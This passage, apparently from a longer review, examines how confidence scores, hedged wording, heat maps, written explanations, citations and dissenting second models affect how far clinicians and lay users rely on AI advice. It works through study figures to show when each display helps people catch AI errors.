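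Estimating uncertainty is harder for language models. They assign a probability to each piece of text they generate, but *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the probability of generating an answer may not reflect whether the answer is true, which is what users want to know. A true statement can have a low probability because there are many other ways to word it. Developers can instead ask the model to rate its own confidence, or rely on the hedges it produces unprompted. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that language models were often overconfident, and that their expressions of confidence and doubt were a poor guide to whether they were right.

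Confidence estimates are well calibrated if 80% of the recommendations shown with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Developers can check this on past cases and, if recommendations labeled 80% were right only 65% of the time, change the label to 65%. The correction holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, so a hospital with different patients or scanners has to check again.

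Even a well-calibrated confidence score reveals errors only if it is lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. A system that is right in 90% of cases could display "90%" beside every recommendation and be perfectly calibrated, but the score would not help the user tell which ones were wrong.

### What a flag tells the user

Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the display flags a recommendation whenever the estimated confidence falls below some threshold. The flag catches 60% of the errors but also appears on 10% of the right answers. In 1,000 cases:

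| | AI wrong | AI right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| No flag | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A flagged recommendation is four times as likely to be wrong as the average one, but it is still right more often than not. In a task with two possible answers, a user who reversed every flagged recommendation would correct 60 errors but introduce 90 new ones, leaving 870 right decisions instead of 900. The flag alone therefore justifies checking a recommendation but not reversing it.

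How much the user gains depends on how accurate the check is. A user who ignores the flagged recommendation and decides alone will do better than the AI only if they are right on more than 60% of flagged cases. At 75%, they would get about 112 of the 150 right instead of 90. But whatever made the case difficult for the model, such as a blurred image, may also make it difficult for the user, so someone who is right 75% of the time overall may do no better than the AI on these cases. A further test that is right 95% of the time, such as a biopsy, would give the correct answer in about 142 of the 150.

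The absence of a flag lowers the probability of an error from 10% to 4.7%, so the user has good reason to trust unflagged recommendations more than before. Yet 40 of the 100 errors are among them. Good calibration doesn't prevent such confident errors. If the display instead showed 60% confidence for the flagged recommendations and 95% for the rest, both figures would be accurate, but 40 wrong recommendations would still appear with 95% confidence. The user would need a reason from outside the display to doubt them.

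Adding a flag can even reduce the number of errors a user finds. Suppose that without the flag, a user superficially checks all 1,000 recommendations and finds half of the 100 errors. With the flag, the user checks only the 150 flagged cases and finds 80% of the 60 errors there, which is 48 errors instead of 50. This could be worthwhile in a busy clinic, since the user does only 15% as many checks, but an evaluation limited to the flagged cases would show the user's detection rate rising from 50% to 80%.

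A more sensitive threshold catches more errors but produces more false alarms. If the flag caught 80% of errors and appeared on 30% of right answers, only 20 errors would go unflagged, but 270 of the 350 flags would be on right answers. Users who find nothing wrong about three times out of four may stop checking carefully. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is and how much work a check takes, so a hospital may reasonably choose a different threshold from the developer's.

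The percentages also change with the AI's accuracy. If the same system is wrong in 30% of cases at another hospital, and the flag still catches 60% of errors and appears on 10% of right answers, then 72% of flagged recommendations are wrong. In a two-answer task, reversing the flagged ones would now improve accuracy. But 16% of the unflagged recommendations are also wrong, which is higher than the AI's overall error rate at the first hospital.

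### Withholding the recommendation

The system could leave out the 150 doubtful recommendations instead of flagging them. A user who is right on 75% of these cases would lose very little, because they should normally override an AI that is right on only 60%. A user who is right on 55% would do better with the AI's answer, despite the flag. Withholding the recommendations therefore makes more sense for specialists than for beginners, although beginners are also more likely to follow wrong advice.

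When the AI gives no recommendation, the screen has to make clear why. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms leaves an image unmarked when it finds nothing. If it also leaves an image unmarked because its confidence is too low, readers may take the missing mark as an all-clear and could miss cancers. In the eye-tracking study of British breast-screening readers, they caught far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them.

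### Putting doubt into words

Once a system has an estimate, it can display the estimate as a number, a graphic or a phrase. Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread numbers and graphics of uncertainty, and that people tend to find words more intuitive. Words are less precise, however. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on how it began:

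| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

Reliance differed by 40 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "quite sure", although few English speakers could say how the two differ in probability. A developer who translates 80% confidence into words may therefore cause too much or too little reliance through the choice of adverb alone. The 4% figure also points to a problem with the flag described above. If a system added "I'm not sure" to its flagged recommendations, users who reacted the same way would reject nearly all of them, even though 60% would be right.

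Developers can test how people read such phrases before using them. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had a language model word the same answer at five levels of certainty, from high confidence to a refusal to reply, and then had people annotate the phrases.

Kim and colleagues tested whether an AI's hedges lead people to better answers. In their preregistered 2024 experiment, 404 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw responses from a fictional search engine based on a language model. For the first of these three groups, the responses had no hedges. For the second, half of the responses contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half contained an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". All participants could use any other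 source they liked.

First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers were more accurate than those of participants who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement appeared to come from less overreliance on the system's wrong answers, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

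The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The search engine was right on only half of the questions. At that accuracy, disagreeing at random with a yes-or-no answer neither helps nor harms on average. The gain must have come from participants who disagreed for better reasons, perhaps after looking at other sources.

The experiment shows that first-person hedges can prompt people to use their own judgement or look elsewhere, but not that the hedges help people find a good system's occasional mistakes. If the system had been right 90% of the time and the hedges had still been random, nine in ten hedged answers would have been right. A user who became generally more sceptical could easily have lost more than they gained.

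Microsoft's design guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* cites the experiment and recommends first-person hedges to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

### Showing clinicians how certain the AI is

There is very little research of this kind with clinicians. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, screened 5,850 articles published up to May 2025 and found 45 studies that met their criteria, including a minimum of 30 health professionals as participants. Only two tested the effect of displaying the AI's certainty. One, on chest X-rays, found that when the AI's certainty was low, an explanation of its advice helped experts but not nonexperts.

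The other was a 2019 online survey that Knoery, Bond and colleagues report in *SPICED-ACS*. They asked 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff to read 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and decide whether each showed a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Twelve of the ECGs did. Most ECGs came with a "computer certainty index for a STEMI", a percentage that the researchers had made up.

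Knoery and colleagues conclude that displaying the index improved accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.063, and Jackson and colleagues repeat this conclusion. The survey's own counts contradict it. Clinicians read 1,868 of 2,535 ECGs correctly with an index (74%) and 574 of 727 without one (79%). The odds ratios that Knoery and colleagues give for each level of the index, converted into percentages, fit these counts:

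| Certainty index displayed | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low (0 to 20%) | 815 | 81% |
| Medium (30 to 60%) | 906 | 75% |
| High (80 to 100%) | 814 | 65% |

Only the high index differed significantly from no index. Both papers suggest automation bias as a possible explanation. The survey is weak evidence that a confident error is the hardest to catch, though the result fits that idea. If clinicians had simply followed the index, they should have done better when it matched the ECG than when it didn't, but Knoery and colleagues found no significant difference. The ECGs with a high index may also have been harder to read. The counts are consistent with each clinician seeing eight ECGs without an index and nine or ten at each level. If everyone saw the same ECGs, their difficulty could explain some or all of the gap.

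The index was also ambiguous. A "certainty index for a STEMI" of 10% could mean that the computer's diagnosis is unreliable, which is a reason to look more closely at the ECG. It could also mean that the patient probably isn't having this kind of heart attack, which is a reason to rule out a STEMI. A display should show the two separately, as the skin-cancer panel did with its two scores.

### Telling users about limitations in advance

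A notice about a system's limitations is easier to provide than a score for each case, and developers can write it before the first patient arrives. Ventura and colleagues tested such a notice in October 2025 with 418 people in Britain who were broadly representative of the population and had no required medical training. Participants first received one of five introductions to the AI:

- no example predictions;
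- two examples in which the AI was confident;
- two in which it was unconfident;
- one of each;
- one of each, plus a notice that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

They then rated 15 cases, giving their trust in each prediction and an estimate of its accuracy.

The researchers expected the notice to bring trust closest to the AI's actual performance. Participants who saw it trusted the predictions more than those who saw no examples (an average of about 0.73 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1) and estimated the AI's accuracy about six percentage points higher. Whether this brought trust closer to the AI's performance depended on how the researchers measured performance. The two groups differed significantly in only three of six comparisons.

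The notice itself may have had no effect. Participants who saw one confident and one unconfident example without the notice gave an average trust rating of about 0.71, not significantly different from the 0.73 with it. The examples could therefore account for most of the increase. Either way, there is no sign that learning about the weakness made people more cautious. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which disclosing figures on the AI's performance to clinicians also raised trust.

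The set of 15 cases a participant saw explained more of the variation in the ratings than the introduction did. But trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants gave ratings but never had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment did not measure overreliance or underreliance.

Even a user who takes the notice seriously can't use it to tell wrong predictions from right ones. It gives them a reason to trust every prediction a little less, but they can't tell from a single image whether the prediction would change if the image were slightly darker. The software could test this itself by analysing several altered copies of each image and flagging any image whose prediction changes. Users would then see a warning about a particular case instead of a general limitation, though developers would still have to measure how many errors these warnings catch.

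### A fall in overrides without any clinicians

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that confidence displays make doctors override AI far less often. It reports that its framework reduced the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, and that the rate was only 1.7% when the AI's confidence was 90 to 99%. The paper describes this as "near-complete clinical acceptance" of high-confidence diagnoses.

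No clinician accepted or overrode anything in the study. The researchers used the records of 6,689 heart and circulatory cases from a Boston hospital, all from between 2001 and 2012. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5, produce a diagnosis for each case and rate its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then combined the model's confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the hospital's records, and the length of its answer. For diagnoses with a moderate clarity rating, the formula was:

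score = 0.60 × confidence + 0.30 × similarity + 0.10 × length

The researchers counted the diagnosis as overridden if the score was below 0.65. The weights and threshold differed for low and high clarity ratings.

The 87.64% came from an earlier version of the formula, before the researchers adjusted its settings. The fall to 33.29% therefore came from changes to the framework, not from changes in anyone's behaviour. Setting the threshold to zero would have reduced the override rate to 0%.

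The low rate for confident diagnoses also follows largely from the formula. Take a diagnosis with full marks for confidence and length but a similarity of only 0.1, the lowest the framework allows. Its score is 0.60 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.73, so the formula accepts it because of its high confidence, although it barely resembles the diagnosis in the records. Yu and colleagues say that they penalised wrong acceptances more heavily than overrides when choosing the settings, but the final formula can still accept such errors.

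A hospital couldn't use this formula to warn doctors, because calculating the similarity requires the final diagnosis. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet compared the formula's decisions with those of real physicians.

There is also no evidence that fewer overrides meant better decisions. The formula accepted 4,462 diagnoses and rejected 2,227. Yu and colleagues had the recorded diagnosis for every case, so they could have counted the wrong diagnoses it accepted and the right ones it rejected, but they report neither number.

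## Explanations and citations as a way to find the AI's mistakes

A doctor who sees a low confidence score learns that a recommendation may be wrong, but not what is wrong with it. An explanation can sometimes show the error. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. A closer look at how it worked showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors of imminent death.

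A doctor who reads "priest's visit" among the reasons for a prediction has a reason to doubt that the prediction is reliable (an undercutting defeater). Somebody presumably called the priest because the patient already seemed to be dying, so the prediction partly reflects what the staff already believe. It may also become less accurate if the hospital changes how it arranges religious visits.

For an explanation to expose an error in this way, it has to show what the output rests on, the user has to see that this is a bad basis, and the user then has to stop relying on the output. That requires three things:

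- The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it identifies what the model really used. If it lists blood pressure when the model relied on the priest, the doctor has nothing to object to.
- The user must know enough to judge the basis. This takes medical knowledge and an understanding of what the display means.
- Checking must cost less than doing the task. A doctor who has to read the whole scan again to judge the explanation may as well ignore the AI, and a doctor in a hurry will accept the output unchecked.

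Even then, an explanation reveals only the errors the AI makes by relying on the wrong factors. The *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) notes that the main factors behind right and wrong predictions may overlap. For example, a model that uses old age and low blood pressure to predict death will give equally sensible reasons for predicting the deaths of some patients who survive.

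### Heat maps that pointed at the wrong part of the X-ray

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians who can review the logic notice when it is bad.

Researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, saw their test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.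 The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only the predictions and 226 to also see heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The accuracy figures below are the baseline plus the reported changes.

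| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Accurate model and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

A clinician who understood the heat map and discarded the biased prediction would have fallen back on their own judgement, which was about 73% accurate. The heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), only about a fifth of what the biased predictions had taken away. The true effect could be nothing or as much as 60% of the loss, but full recovery is unlikely.

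The heat maps in the pneumonia example were faithful, since the model used the bones and the maps highlighted them. Participants also had the relevant medical knowledge, because any clinician knows that pneumonia is in the lungs. Jabbour comments that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Somebody who doesn't realise that the colours mark the model's evidence can look at a highlighted collarbone and conclude nothing from it.

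Most real errors are also less obvious. If a model bases its prediction on the right patch of lung but gets the diagnosis wrong, its heat map still looks fine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI, but trusting every output more does not help anyone find the wrong ones.

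### Reasons written to fit the answer

A language model can explain its advice in sentences, so users don't have to interpret a heat map. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with older kinds. It is the preprint of an article that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some participants also saw a heat map, some saw similar images with the same label as the prediction, and some read a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's answers without AI.

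| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each kind of explanation made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and written explanations had the largest effect. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised participants' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would be better than none whenever the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases. In this experiment it was right in 83%, so written explanations produced both the most overreliance and the highest average gain, although the differences in overall accuracy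 between the displays were not significant.

The written explanations were not faithful in the sense above. A separate network classified the photographs, and GPT-4V wrote reasons based on that network's predictions. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V produced the matching textbook sign: "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Such text describes what would support the answer rather than what the network relied on, so it reads much the same when the answer is wrong. When the AI was right, participants relied more on written explanations than on heat maps or similar images, and the difference was more noticeable for explanations that three dermatologists had graded as poor.

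Developers can also weaken faithfulness while trying to make explanations more useful. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built explanations for a system that recommends insulin doses to hospital patients. Their method scores how much each factor, such as a blood sugar reading, contributed to the dose. It chooses the scores that minimise

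misfit to the dosing model + penalty for breaking medical rules

The second term pulls the scores towards what three experts considered medically sensible. He and colleagues report that it reduced the number of unreasonable explanations. But this penalty changes only the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model relied on something absurd, the penalty could hide that from clinicians and so remove their reason to doubt its advice. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately and senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, yet both groups felt more confident.

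### Whether expertise protects doctors

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of skin diseases. The AI was right about four times in five. Its wrong suggestions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians form a view of the case first and use what they know to test the AI's answer, so they notice when its explanation is bad.

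The physicians' accuracy without AI makes this doubtful. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could rarely have replaced a right answer. With AI, their first choice was right in about 33% of cases. Even if the AI was right in all of those, the physicians put its correct diagnosis first in less than half of the cases where it gave one. Some listed it second or third, which raised the share of cases with a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list from 16% without AI to about 60% with it. Their apparent resistance to wrong advice may partly be reluctance to put any AI advice first.

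A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students did the same task as the physicians. The students relied more on the AI than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They gained 8.1 points less when it came with written explanations, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.27).

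### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

When a language model makes the diagnosis itself, the reasoning and the answer at least come from the same system. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

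| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues report separate results for correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. They conclude that this reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors, but radiologists who read it followed wrong advice about as often as those who read the short answer. If anything, those who read the reasoning were more willing to follow correct advice. That would usefully reduce underreliance, but it doesn't help anyone find a mistake.

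Part of the gain also came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage was no longer significant. A statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning over the short answer (P = 0.016), so the format itself may have some effect. The experiment compared longer explanations with shorter ones and did not test whether either is better than a bare diagnosis. Even the "short answers" averaged 63 words, and the example in the paper gives reasons for its conclusion.

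The list of five diagnoses had the worst result. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, yet radiologists who saw the list usually followed its first suggestion when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. This is plausible but uncertain, because the study had only 20 cases. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of them in the list format, five with short answers and four with step-by-step reasoning, so a few unusually convincing errors could account for much of the difference.

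### Citations

A citation seems to give users an independent check that a model's account of its own reasoning can't, because someone else wrote the source and users can read it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors use citations from CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before it answers. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

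Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, though some of these changes might have come from simply looking at the question twice. Chanda and colleagues used the two measures of reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, and split the results by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
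|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own right answer when they found no support for the AI's wrong one, but they abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when they thought they saw support. The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the 35% has a confidence interval of 17% to 53%.

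The table also does not show that the citations caused the switching. The researchers did not vary the support experimentally. They asked physicians for their opinion of it after showing them CORA's answer, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously. No group saw the answers without citations, so we can't tell how often the same wrong answers would have persuaded physicians anyway.

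Still, the physicians' judgements of support contained real information. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the majority found support for 154 of CORA's answers. Of these, 93% were right, compared with 66% of the other 38. Converted into counts:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority found support | 143 | 11 |
| Majority found no support | 25 | 13 |

Wrong answers were 3.6 times as likely as right ones to lack support (13 of 24 versus 25 of 168). Of the answers without support, 34% were wrong, compared with 12.5% of all answers. Missing support is therefore a good reason to look further, though about two in three unsupported answers were still right. Eleven of the 24 wrong answers seemed to have support, so a reader who relied on this check alone would have missed nearly half of the errors.

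Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can appear to support a wrong answer because it is about the right disease and the right drug, even if it lacks the fact that settles the question. They attribute the failure to the display, which made wrong answers look well founded, rather than to the physicians' judgement. But the physicians had to say whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer, and many got that wrong for these answers. The conditions were also unusually favourable to careful reading. The physicians had to rate every passage before they could go on, the software highlighted relevant sentences, and the researchers excluded questions with more than five sources because they would have taken too long to read.

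Without such a requirement, people seldom read the sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments in which language models' answers came with links. In one, participants clicked at least one link only 22 to 28% of the time. In the experiment on hedges by Kim and colleagues, the click rate for health questions was about 7%. Yet in the first experiment, where the researchers had checked that the sources contained correct information, answers with sources were associated with less overreliance. Chanda and colleagues mention another study, of nonexperts, in which even randomly chosen citations raised trust. Users thus often respond to the presence of a citation without reading the source.

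### When checking is worth the effort

Skipping a source can be a reasonable decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in earlier work that people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit, and that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make checking cheap. In a simple version of this idea, a check pays off if

P(AI wrong) × P(check reveals the error) × cost of the error > cost of the check

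Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a check reveals half of its errors, and an undetected error adds an hour of work later. A check then saves an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes, so it is worth making only if it takes less time than that. If the AI's error rate drops to 2%, the saving falls to 36 seconds, and users will reasonably check less. In medicine, an error can do far more harm than an hour of extra work, but most of that harm falls on the patient, while the doctor has to make the check. The calculation also omits the correct recommendations that users reject after a misleading check.

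A heat map on an X-ray does little to make the AI's answer easier to check, because a doctor who wants to know whether the highlighted patch is pneumonia has to read the X-ray, which was the original task. A passage from a guideline helps more, since reading a paragraph is quicker than searching the whole guideline. *In Search of Verifiability*, a review by Fok and Weld, supports this. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) summarises the review as finding that people working with explained AI mostly fail to outperform both the AI alone and themselves alone, unless the explanation helps them verify the answer.

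Solomon and colleagues tried to make an AI's chest X-ray diagnoses easier to verify. They retrieved four images in which physicians had confirmed the same disease and displayed them next to the AI's diagnosis, so that a doctor could see whether the patient's X-ray resembled them. They tested this on 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, with an AI that was right in two-thirds of cases.

| Display | Physicians' accuracy, AI right | Physicians' accuracy, AI wrong |
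|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and comparison cases | 69% | 27% |

Physicians' overall accuracy was about 55% with comparison cases and 52% with the AI's diagnosis alone. Solomon and colleagues give the overall figure with comparison cases as 70%, but that is the rounded accuracy for cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the comparison cases made no difference. The wrong diagnoses also did little harm, probably because these X-rays were so hard that few physicians read them correctly without AI.

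The retrieved images all show the disease that the AI has named. If the AI mistakes fluid around the lung for an enlarged heart, the doctor sees four enlarged hearts and no example of fluid. To recognise the mistake, the doctor has to notice that the patient's image matches these poorly, without seeing what a better match would look like. Xu and colleagues recommend similar images for lay users because the images encourage active comparison. In their experiment, however, when the AI was wrong, lay people lost more accuracy with similar images (17.0 points) than with the prediction alone (14.6 points).

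Warren and colleagues gave users material that could contradict the AI. Their 208 online participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI verdict of true or false that was wrong for half of the claims. All participants could open two evidence documents in the same window before choosing to use the verdict or do more research. Only the explanation varied between groups. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty score.

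| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The explanations did not significantly reduce or increase overreliance. Participants in all three groups were about twice as likely to use a right verdict as a wrong one. They also read far more than people who get links, with about 64% opening both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among those without an explanation and 55 to 57% among those with one, which suggests some participants read the explanation instead of the evidence.

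Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much they reduced overreliance. Choosing "Do more research" is also easier than declaring the AI wrong, and in a clinic it would take up someone's time. But the contrast with the other experiments suggests that a useful check should be independent of the AI's answer. An explanation that starts from that answer, whether it is text from a language model or a set of matching images, tends to support it even when it is wrong. A document written independently can contradict the answer, as can the conclusion of a second model. Several participants reported doubting the AI because its explanation didn't match the documents.

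A citation can still fail this test if the system picks passages because they fit its answer. CORA avoided the most obvious version of this problem by retrieving its passages before it answered, but the language model then chose which ones to cite.

Independent evidence also has to be good, and users can't always tell whether it is. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that familiar ones would not sway participants. Some participants tried to guess the sources from the writing style, and one said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing in the documents showed whether the sources were respectable.

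## Showing the case against the recommendation

Solomon and colleagues showed doctors comparison X-rays only of the disease the AI had named. Adding X-rays of a rival diagnosis could have given the doctors a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the recommendation was false. Several research groups have built displays that show users such reasons. The displays differ in where the opposing case comes from, and this difference matters a good deal.

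### A second model that disagrees

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, compare the user of an AI system to a judge in a courtroom, who should hear both sides. Their design needs two models, f and g, trained on the same data. For a case x, an explanation of g's prediction is a dissenting explanation if

f(x) ≠ g(x)

The second model gives a different answer, and the user sees why. Any standard method of explaining predictions can generate the explanation.

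Reingold and colleagues tested the idea on reviews of Chicago hotels. Guests wrote half of the reviews, and paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website wrote the other half. In earlier research, unaided people told the two apart at most 62% of the time, while a simple classifier was right 87% of the time. This classifier was the first model, and a small neural network was the second. An explanation method called LIME identified the words that most influenced each prediction, and the display highlighted them.

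The 178 online participants all judged the same 20 reviews with the same 20 predictions, eight of which were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four displays:

- the first model's prediction alone;
- the prediction with the words that supported it;
- the prediction with its supporting words, then the second model's opposite prediction with its own supporting words;
- the prediction with the first model's words for both sides, in two colours.

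Participants who saw the second model's dissent followed wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw only the supporting words (p < 0.001) or those who saw pros and cons from a single model (p = 0.009). Reingold and colleagues conclude that the benefit did not come simply from having more to read. But the dissent display also told participants that another model had reached the opposite answer, which the single-model display did not. No group saw this opposing answer without the highlighted words, so the answer alone may have caused the effect. A few participants said they had followed whichever prediction had more highlighting, which does not require judging the arguments.

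Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the paper presents this as a reduction in overreliance without a loss of accuracy. But with about 45 people per group, accuracy could have fallen without the difference being significant. Even if accuracy stayed exactly the same, underreliance must have risen, because overreliance fell. For example, if overreliance fell by 15 percentage points, the average participant rejected 1.2 more of the eight wrong predictions. To keep accuracy the same, that participant must also have rejected 1.2 more of the 12 right ones, a 10-point rise in underreliance.

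Those gains and losses balance only because the AI was wrong so often. If it were right on 87 of 100 reviews, and participants saw dissent on every one and reacted to it in the same way, they would reject about two more wrong predictions and about nine more right ones.

### Dissent that occurs naturally and dissent on demand

The two models disagreed on only 10% of the test set, and the researchers picked the 20 reviews from those cases. In ordinary use, a user would seldom see a dissenting explanation, and seeing one would be informative. If the two models are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements.

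Reingold and colleagues also trained other versions of the second model, some of them with a penalty for agreeing with the first. The test set had 320 reviews, and the first model got 38 of them wrong. Converted into counts, their averages over five training runs are:

| Training of second model | Reviews with dissent | Dissent right | Dissent wrong | First model's errors without dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
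| Ordinary | 28 | 15 | 13 | 23 |
| Strong penalty for agreeing | 53 | 14 | 39 | 24 |

With ordinary training, the first model was wrong in 15 of the 28 reviews that drew dissent, compared with 23 of the other 292. Dissent was therefore a good reason to look again, but 23 of the 38 errors drew none because both models made them. The penalty nearly doubled the number of dissents without catching any more errors. The problem was milder with another training method, where 11 of 28 dissents were right before the push for disagreement and 15 of 48 were right after it.

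The share of cases on which two models disagree cannexceed the sum of their error rates. If each is wrong in 5% of cases, they can disagree in at most 10%, and only if they are never wrong on the same case. More accurate models will therefore naturally disagree less often.

A developer who wants an opposing argument for every recommendation can generate one. Reingold and colleagues took the case being decided, labelled it with the opposite answer, added it to a small training set and trained a new model. With 320 training examples, the new model gave the opposite answer 91% of the time and was still 84% accurate overall. But if the software can produce an opposing argument for nearly any case, the existence of one is not evidence that this recommendation is wrong. The user has to judge the argument on its merits, and if the AI is right 90% of the time in a two-answer task, nine in ten of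 these arguments favour the wrong answer.

### Evidence for and against each option

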